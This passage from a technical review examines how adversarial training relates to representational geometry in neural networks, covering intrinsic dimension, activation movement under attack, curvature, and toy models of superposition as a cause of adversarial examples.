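In BERT, a language model that classifies text, the lowest value is in the last layer. Altinisik and colleagues froze all the layers before it and trained only the rest against perturbations of that layer's activations. On Yelp reviews, average accuracy under three word-substitution attacks rose from 8.0% to 75.9%. The frozen layers' activations didn't change, so their geometry can't explain the gain. At least for attacks on text, robustness can change a great deal while most of a network's representations stay fixed.

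*Pre-processing and Compression* (2024) reports that the highest dimension reached in a network's hidden layers correlates strongly with the dimension of its training images. This matters for any future experiment on the robustified dataset because rebuilding the images could change their dimension. The dimension of the activations might then change too, even if the network's reliance on fragile patterns had no direct effect on its geometry.

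Nearest-neighbour estimates also lose precision at the values such an experiment would have to compare. Magai and Ayzenberg tested several estimators on generated images whose maximum dimension they could set in advance. For maximums of 24, 64 and 96, the two-nearest-neighbour method gave estimates of 24, 38 and 36. Rajput's estimates of 42.3 for the standard transformer and 44.1 for the adversarially trained one are too close to establish a difference, especially since Rajput did not repeat this measurement in the later replication runs.

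### How activations move under attack

Chopra, Halbe and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Robustness*, tracked how local intrinsic dimension, an estimate of dimension made separately around each point, changes under attack. They fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images to captions, on ImageNet, and compared clean images with PGD-attacked images at 4/255 and with images from other sources, such as pictures in different styles.

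| Fine-tuning method | Change in dimension, other sources | Change in dimension, attack | Similarity of class centres, clean and attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.7 | +6.5 | 0.48 |
| WiSE-FT (stays close to the original weights) | +1.1 | +5.6 | 0.57 |
| TeCoA (adversarial training) | +4.7 | +2.9 | 0.72 |
| GRACE (their own method) | +1.8 | +2.5 | 0.85 |

Attacks raised the local dimension of the penultimate-layer activations under every method, but by less than half as much after adversarial fine-tuning as after standard fine-tuning. The class centres also moved less. GRACE trains on attacked images while keeping the weights near their original values and the activations for clean and attacked copies of each image close together.

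On images from other sources, dimension rose most with adversarial fine-tuning and least with WiSE-FT, but WiSE-FT had 0% accuracy under attack. A network that is stable under one kind of change to the images may therefore not be stable under another. The table gives only changes in dimension, so it doesn't show which network's activations had the lower dimension to begin with.

In *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026) directly measured how far attacks move images in a network's internal representation. They trained 48 small fully connected networks on MNIST digits, three in the standard way and the rest against one of three single-step attacks at one of five strengths. They mapped each network's penultimate-layer activations into three dimensions and computed how far an attack moved an image relative to the typical distance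 between two clean images. Attacks moved images no farther in any adversarially trained network than in the standard ones, regardless of the attack or its strength.

They also report that the defences ranked in opposite orders on accuracy and geometry. The networks trained against an attack they call $\ell_\infty$ lost the least accuracy under that attack, but their activations moved the most on average across all three attacks. However, the attacks differ greatly in difficulty. The $\ell_\infty$ attack changes only the most sensitive pixel by the full limit and the others by less, while the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel by the full limit. At one strength, a standard network lost 5.5 points of accuracy under the $\ell_\infty$ attack and 23.2 under FGSM.

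When all networks are tested under the same attack, the disagreement between accuracy loss and movement mostly disappears. At the largest FGSM strength, the standard networks lost 85.6 points of accuracy, the $\ell_\infty$-trained ones 72.1 and the FGSM-trained ones 32.6. Their average movements followed the same order, at 0.414, 0.300 and 0.206. The proportions still differ, since $\ell_\infty$ training reduced movement by more than a quarter but accuracy loss by only about a sixth.

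### Curvature

Kaufman and Azencot estimated how sharply the set of activations bends at each layer of standard image classifiers. They showed that this curvature can't be inferred from dimension. Curvature rose steeply over the first layers, stayed level through most of the network and rose again near the output. Untrained networks did not show this pattern. The size of the final rise correlated strongly with how well a network generalised. Mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels, gave flatter representations.

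Nobody appears to have compared this curvature between standard and adversarially trained networks. Two related findings concern other kinds of curvature and don't determine how much the activations bend. Adversarial training flattens the decision boundary in pixel space around test images. Chopra and colleagues found that adversarial fine-tuning roughly halved the sharpest curvature of the loss as a function of the network's weights.

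### Why the measurements disagree

The table lists the comparisons between more and less robust networks. "Direction of change" describes the more robust network.

| Study | Object measured | Estimator | Layer | Networks compared | Direction of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisse and colleagues | All images | Directions covering 99% of variation | Last two hidden layers | Adversarial, standard | Almost none |
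| Cisse and colleagues | All images | Directions covering 99% of variation | Last two hidden layers | Parseval, standard | Much higher dimension |
| Leavitt and Morcos | All images | Components covering 95% of variance | Early layers | High, low class selectivity | Lower dimension |
| Dapello and colleagues | Perturbed copies of one image | Manifold width | Through the network | Adversarial, standard | Narrower |
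| Dapello and colleagues | Attacked images of one class | Growth in manifold width | Penultimate | Adversarial, standard | Less growth |
| Su and colleagues | Training images of one class | Spread within classes | Middle layers | Adversarial, standard | Less compact |
| Rajput | Images of one class | Distance within classes ÷ distance between centres | Embedding | Adversarial, standard | Looser |
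| Rajput | Embeddings | Intrinsic dimension | Embedding | Adversarial, standard | Too small to tell |
| Chopra and colleagues | Clean and attacked images | Change in local intrinsic dimension | Penultimate | Adversarial, standard fine-tuning | Smaller rise |
| Ismalej and colleagues | Clean and attacked copies of an image | Relative distance moved | Penultimate, mapped to three dimensions | Adversarial, standard | Less movement |

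Much of the apparent conflict comes from measuring different things, either the spread of a class's images or the spread of perturbed copies of a single image. Suppose the centres of two classes lie 10 units apart. In a standard network, images of a class stay within 1 unit of their centre, but an attack can move any of them by 9. In a robust network, images of a class lie up to 3 units from their centre, but an attack moves them by only 1. An attack can push the standard network's images past the midpoint between the classes, but not the robust network's. A robust network can therefore have more widely spread classes and still move images less under attack, and the evidence for both is reasonably consistent across studies.

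The results on dimension conflict more seriously, partly because counting high-variance directions can miss differences in low-variance ones, where one would look for the effect of non-robust features. In the last layers of a classifier, most of the variance lies between class centres, so the number of directions needed to explain 99% of the variance across all images tends to be close to the number of classes. In the 2017 study, the standard and adversarially trained networks both had 8 to 10 such directions for ten classes.

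These studies show that robust networks can have higher- or lower-dimensional activations than standard ones, depending on the method used to make them robust. The Parseval constraint preserves variation in many directions, the selectivity term concentrates class information in fewer units, and adversarial training does neither explicitly.

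## Toy networks in which every feature is known

Measurements of dimension don't show how many features a layer holds, because a layer can represent more features than it has units, which is called superposition. The features' directions then overlap, so a change to one feature shifts the readings of others. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied this effect in small networks whose features they chose, so they could read each feature's direction off the weights. Researchers have since used the same kind of network to investigate whether the overlap causes adversarial examples and whether robust training reduces the overlap.

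### Arrows that share a plane

Suppose a layer has two units, so its activations are points in a plane. Each feature is an arrow of length 1, and a feature active at strength $a$ moves the activation $a$ units in the direction of its arrow. The next layer reads a feature by measuring how far the activation extends in that direction. If two arrows are at right angles, neither feature affects the reading of the other.

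A third arrow must overlap with at least one of the first two. If the three arrows point 120° apart, the overlap (the dot product) of any two is $-0.5$. Activating feature 1 at strength 1 gives a reading of 1 for feature 1 and $-0.5$ for each of the others. Networks often apply a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and so removes both false readings.

With five arrows 72° apart, each overlaps its two neighbours by 0.31, and ReLU doesn't remove a positive reading. The network can subtract 0.31 from every reading, which works when only one feature is active. But if feature 1 is absent and both its neighbours are active at strength 1, its reading is 0.62, and half of that remains after the subtraction. Superposition therefore causes little error when features are rare and seldom occur together, but an attacker can combine features that never occur together in natural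 data.

The effect grows with the number of arrows. When 100 arrows spread as evenly as possible over 20 dimensions, the squared overlaps of one arrow with all 100, itself included, add up to $100/20 = 5$. The arrow's overlap with itself contributes 1 and the other 99 contribute 4, so a typical overlap is $\sqrt{4/99} \approx 0.2$. If an attacker can change every feature by 0.1, changing only the target moves its reading by 0.1. Changing all 100, each in the direction that helps, moves it by about $0.1 \times (1 + 99 \times 0.2) \approx 2.1$, or 21 times as far. Under an $\ell_2$ limit, the attacker has to divide a fixed length among the features, so changing all of them moves the reading only $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.2$ times as far as changing the target alone.

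### More features per dimension, more damage

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained 30 networks to reproduce an input of 100 features after passing it through 20 hidden units. The output is $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$, where the columns of $W$ are the arrows that represent the features. Across the networks, they varied how often each feature was active, from always to a tenth of the time. When features are always active, the network does best by representing a few of them and ignoring the rest. When features are rarely active, it represents more of them in the same hidden units.

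A represented feature has an arrow of length about 1 and an ignored feature one of length about 0, so the sum of the squared weights roughly counts the represented features. Dividing by the 20 hidden units gives the features per dimension, and a value above 1 means superposition. (Their printed formula divides by $n$, their symbol for the 100 features, but a threshold of 1 makes sense only with the hidden units.)

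Gorton and Lewis's main attack takes one gradient step to raise the reconstruction error, with an $\ell_2$ length 10% of the average input's. Networks with more features per dimension were more vulnerable. With Elhage and colleagues' attack, which targets one output at a time, the correlation between features per dimension and vulnerability was about 0.99. Vulnerability dipped where the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. Each feature then overlaps with only one other, so the attacker may have few overlaps to combine, but Gorton and Lewis don't have an explanation for the dip.

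Part of the trend could arise simply because networks with more superposition respond to more inputs, which would increase the damage from an attack even if their features didn't overlap. The comparison network has no superposition, so it represents at most 20 of the 100 features, and an attacker can't change its output through the inputs it ignores.

Gorton and Lewis then trained new networks with half the loss on clean inputs and half on attacked ones. At a given rate of feature activity, these networks had fewer features per dimension and were less vulnerable. In the pair of networks they compared in detail, features overlapped about twice as much on average in the standard network as in the robust one. The pattern of overlap looked similar before and after adversarial training. The robust networks were also often harder to fool than expected from their features per dimension, and Gorton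 and Lewis conjecture that some arrangements of overlap are less vulnerable to attack than others.

Reducing superposition need not change the dimension of a layer's activations. If the features vary independently and equally, and their vectors spread evenly over the 20 hidden dimensions, the activations have the same variance in every direction, so their participation ratio is 20 whether the network represents 100 features or 20. Estimates of how many directions the activations fill therefore can't show how many features share those directions.

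### Why the evidence from ResNet-18 is indirect

Nobody has a full list of the features in an image network, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders to estimate superposition in ImageNet ResNet-18s. A sparse autoencoder learns a set of directions, here eight times as many as the layer has units, and reconstructs each activation as a sum of a few of them. Reconstruction should be harder when a layer packs in more features, because the autoencoder needs more directions, more features are active at once, and similar directions are easier to confuse.

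Gorton and Lewis compared a standard network with networks trained against $\ell_2$ perturbations of size 1, 3 and 5. They used an autoencoder to rebuild each network's activations, with at most 8, 16 or 32 directions per activation. At each limit, the error was lower for more robust networks. They infer that robust training reduces superposition, and say they can't think of another change that would lower the error.

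Lower reconstruction error could also have other causes. If all images of a class produce nearly the same activations, as in neural collapse, a few directions are enough to rebuild them well, however much the features overlap. But a cloud that varies independently and equally in 512 perpendicular directions has no superposition, and no autoencoder could rebuild it accurately from 32 of them. Gorton and Lewis standardised each network's activations, which removes differences in average and scale but not in how the remaining variation is organised. A useful control would be to train the same autoencoders on random data with the same covariance as each network's activations. If the random data matched to the robust networks were also easier to rebuild, those networks' lower error wouldn't be evidence of less superposition.

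The paper's description of the networks is also inconsistent. It gives the four measured stages widths of 256 to 2,048 units, which are those of a ResNet-50, while the last stage of a ResNet-18 has 512.

Gorton and Lewis also counted the active autoencoder features. In the last stage, an average of 126 were active for clean images, 128 under a single-step attack and 351 under PGD. The rise under PGD would be expected if attacks work by adding many small overlaps. It could also occur if PGD produced activations unlike those the autoencoder had learned to rebuild, since it may need many features to approximate them.

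### Predicting an attack from the overlaps

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used toy classifiers. Each class has its own input values, and the correct label is the class whose values have the largest sum. One linear layer compresses the input into a few hidden units, and another turns those into class scores. Because the sums determine the label, the researchers could recompute it after an attack and count only the cases where the network's answer was wrong.

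In such a network, let $v_i$ be the arrow of input $i$ and $w_c$ the direction that the network uses to read class $c$. The best $\ell_2$ attack that raises the score of class $t$ relative to class $s$ changes input $i$ in proportion to

$$v_i^\top (w_t - w_s).$$

Suppose there are three classes with one input each, two hidden units, and $w_c = v_c$. Class 1 points east, class 2 north and class 3 north-east. An attack from class 1 to class 2 must move the activation north-west. It lowers input 1 and raises input 2 by equal amounts, and leaves input 3 unchanged because north-east is perpendicular to north-west. If class 3 points south-east instead, the formula gives $-1$ for input 1, $+1$ for input 2 and $-1.41$ for input 3. The attack now makes its largest change to an input unrelated to either class. Both networks use the same two dimensions, so the rank of the representation can't explain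 the difference.

Perturbations that PGD found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this formula. This is weak evidence about superposition, because PGD follows the gradient, and the gradient of a linear network has this form whether or not its features overlap. Varying the compression gives better evidence. With as many hidden units as classes, 1,000 attacks produced no genuine mistakes at any size tested. The table gives robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 0.2.

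| Hidden units | 1 class per unit | 2 classes per unit | 3 classes per unit | 4 classes per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

More classes make the task harder, but that can't explain the whole fall, because ten classes in five units kept 87.2% accuracy while eight classes in two units kept 11.1%.

Overlap can also explain why attacks transfer between networks. Rotating all the arrows together leaves every overlap unchanged, so two networks with the same arrangement have the same best attack even if their weights differ. When the inputs were independent, networks trained from different random weights learned different arrangements, and 5% of attacks transferred. When Stevinson and colleagues made neighbouring classes tend to be active together, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred.

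Results on photographs are weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with a narrow layer just before the class scores. For each successful attack, they measured how much the perturbation shifted the scores of classes other than the source and target, and correlated this with the overlaps in the final weights. On CIFAR-10 the average correlation was 0.89 with two units in the narrow layer and 0.16 with ten. With two units, every change in the class scores comes from movement within a single plane, so a strong correlation is hard to avoid.

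Robust accuracy hardly depended on the width of the narrow layer. Widening it from two units to ten reduced the average overlap between class directions in the last layer from 0.61 to 0.12, but accuracy under an $\ell_\infty$ attack of 2/255 only rose from 11.5% to 13.8%. Stevinson and colleagues take this as evidence that low capacity isn't the cause of vulnerability, and conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. Features in earlier layers may also overlap, though, and changing the width of the narrow layer doesn't control for that.

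### Features labelled robust or non-robust in advance

In Gorton and Lewis's networks, features per dimension could fall either because robust training shortens every arrow a little or because it removes some features entirely. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, counted the removed features in the same kind of network, treating a feature as removed if its arrow was shorter than 0.01. When all features were equally strong, adversarial training removed more features than standard training at all four levels of sparsity (the probability that a feature is inactive) tested, which were 0.78, 0.80, 0.88 and 0.90. Elimadi chose this range because the difference appeared consistently there, so the agreement across levels isn't independent evidence of how general the effect is.

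In the main experiment, Elimadi chose 30 of the 100 features at random to be robust and gave them an amplitude of 6.0. The other 70, labelled non-robust, had an amplitude of 0.2. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly those 70 at every sparsity level, while the standard network dropped none at the two highest levels. Elimadi concludes that adversarial training reduces superposition by causing the network to drop non-robust features, which leaves fewer to represent.

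The clean split depends on the feature strengths and the size of the attack. Ignoring an active strong feature can add up to $6^2 = 36$ to the squared error, which is 900 times the maximum of $0.2^2 = 0.04$ for a faint one. The attack's $\ell_2$ length is 10% of the average input's, or roughly 0.9 to 1.4 for these data. That is at least four times the full strength of a faint feature, so a network that reconstructed such a feature under attack would mostly be reconstructing the attack.

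"Non-robust" therefore means "faint" here. Under the 2019 definition, a non-robust feature must also predict the label, but this task has no labels because the network only reproduces its input. For this reason, Elimadi acknowledges that calling the faint features non-robust is an approximation. The experiment can't show whether adversarial training would drop a faint feature that a classifier needs. In the two-Gaussian example, the best robust classifier reduced its weight on the faint coordinate but kept some. Elimadi takes the idea that non-robust features are weaker and more numerous from Li and Li's patch-based theory. That theory does involve classification, but its features never overlap.

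Elimadi also reports that the dropped features interfered more with other features than the retained ones did, but this result needs checking. The paper defines the interference matrix as $WW^\top$, which has a row for each of the 20 hidden units. Comparing dropped and retained features requires $W^\top W$, which has a row for each of the 100 features. The error may be only in the notation. Even with the right matrix, the comparison may be unreliable, because Elimadi normalises the weights first, which scales a dropped feature's nearly zero weight vector up to unit length. The direction of that vector may be little more than what was left over from training.

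The count of dropped features doesn't have this problem, and it is a clear example of how removing faint features can change the geometry of a representation. The robust network represents 30 features, instead of up to 100, in 20 dimensions. It still has superposition, at about 1.5 features per dimension.

### Two explanations of the same perturbation

Ilyas and colleagues locate non-robust features in the data, while superposition is a property of how a network stores features. Stevinson and colleagues point out that the same feature could be robust in a network that gives it a separate direction and fragile in one where it overlaps with others. Their toy data contain no faint patterns, but their networks become vulnerable once compression forces the classes to overlap. The two-Gaussian classifier is vulnerable without compression because one of its two inputs is faint but predictive. Superposition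 and faint predictive features can therefore each produce adversarial examples without the other.

The 2019 definition doesn't clearly distinguish fragile patterns in the pictures from fragile signals inside the network, because the network's signal for "wheel" counts as one feature, including any interference from other features. That signal predicts the label on ordinary pictures, but an attacker may be able to reverse it by adding small amounts of many unrelated features. If so, it counts as a useful, non-robust feature even if the wheel itself is large and obvious. Superposition can thus turn a robust pattern in the pictures into a fragile signal inside the network.

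The relabelled datasets are a sharper test of the difference. Ilyas and colleagues argue that a new network can learn the real classes from them because the perturbations contain faint patterns of the target class. Gorton and Lewis propose that the perturbations encode interfering combinations of circuits that are useful in their own right. They don't test this, and interference alone doesn't explain why the new network would classify real images correctly. Suppose the arrow for "deer" happens to overlap with those for "wheel" and "brick". An attack could raise the deer score by adding faint wheels and bricks, but a new network trained on the result would learn that wheels and bricks indicate deer, which wouldn't help it recognise real deer.

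The toy geometry suggests how both could contribute. With 100 arrows spread evenly over 20 dimensions, the best $\ell_2$ attack on one reading puts a fifth of its squared length on the target feature and four fifths on the features that overlap with it. A new network could learn the correct relation from the first part and a false one from the rest. It would then score above chance and below a network trained on ordinary pictures, as the networks trained on relabelled CIFAR-10 did. But the correct relation comes from a small amount of a feature that predicts the class, so here the superposition account relies on the same thing as the account it is meant to replace. Repeating the relabelling on toy networks, where each feature's contribution is known, would test this directly.

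Superposition is more helpful in explaining the perturbations that Nakkiran designed not to transfer, which the features account leaves unexplained. Interference that depends on how one network arranges its features would produce perturbations that don't transfer to other networks. Similarly, only 5% of the attacks on networks trained on independent inputs transferred.

### How much superposition real networks have

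Whether these results matter for photographs depends on how much unrelated features overlap in real networks. Much of the early evidence of overlap came from neurons that seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as one in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who had helped find that evidence, argued that researchers had misread it.

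In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "neuron poles" and estimates that, in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of these poles have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with newer architectural improvements, keeping the same size and training data, and could easily interpret 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer. Smaller versions had neurons for broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, and did not combine unrelated concepts. Cammarata concludes that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1, but describes the essay as a working hypothesis.

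Studies of language models provide similar evidence. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. But Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*.

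A network can have superposition even when each neuron represents a single feature, as the title of *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* (Chan, 2024) suggests. In the toy networks of Gorton and Lewis, each of the 100 output units reconstructs one feature by design, but the features overlap in the 20 hidden units that feed the output units. Real networks have similar bottlenecks. A ResNet-18 computes 1,000 ImageNet class scores from 512 activations, so at least some of the class directions must overlap, even if each neuron is easy to interpret.

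The studies of neurons also concentrate on strong activations, while an attack that exploits overlap adds up many weak effects. Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised a language model's loss by only 2.9%. This shows that weak activations matter little on ordinary text. Small overlaps in the toy networks also do little harm on ordinary inputs, where few of them act together, and do most of their damage when an attacker coordinates them.

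Cammarata's image classifiers would allow a more direct test. The neurons of the retrained InceptionV1 no longer seem to mix unrelated concepts. If the network is still as easy to fool as the original, mixing within neurons can't be the main cause of its adversarial examples. If it is much harder to fool, that would support the superposition explanation in a real image network, unless the architectural changes made it more robust in some other way.
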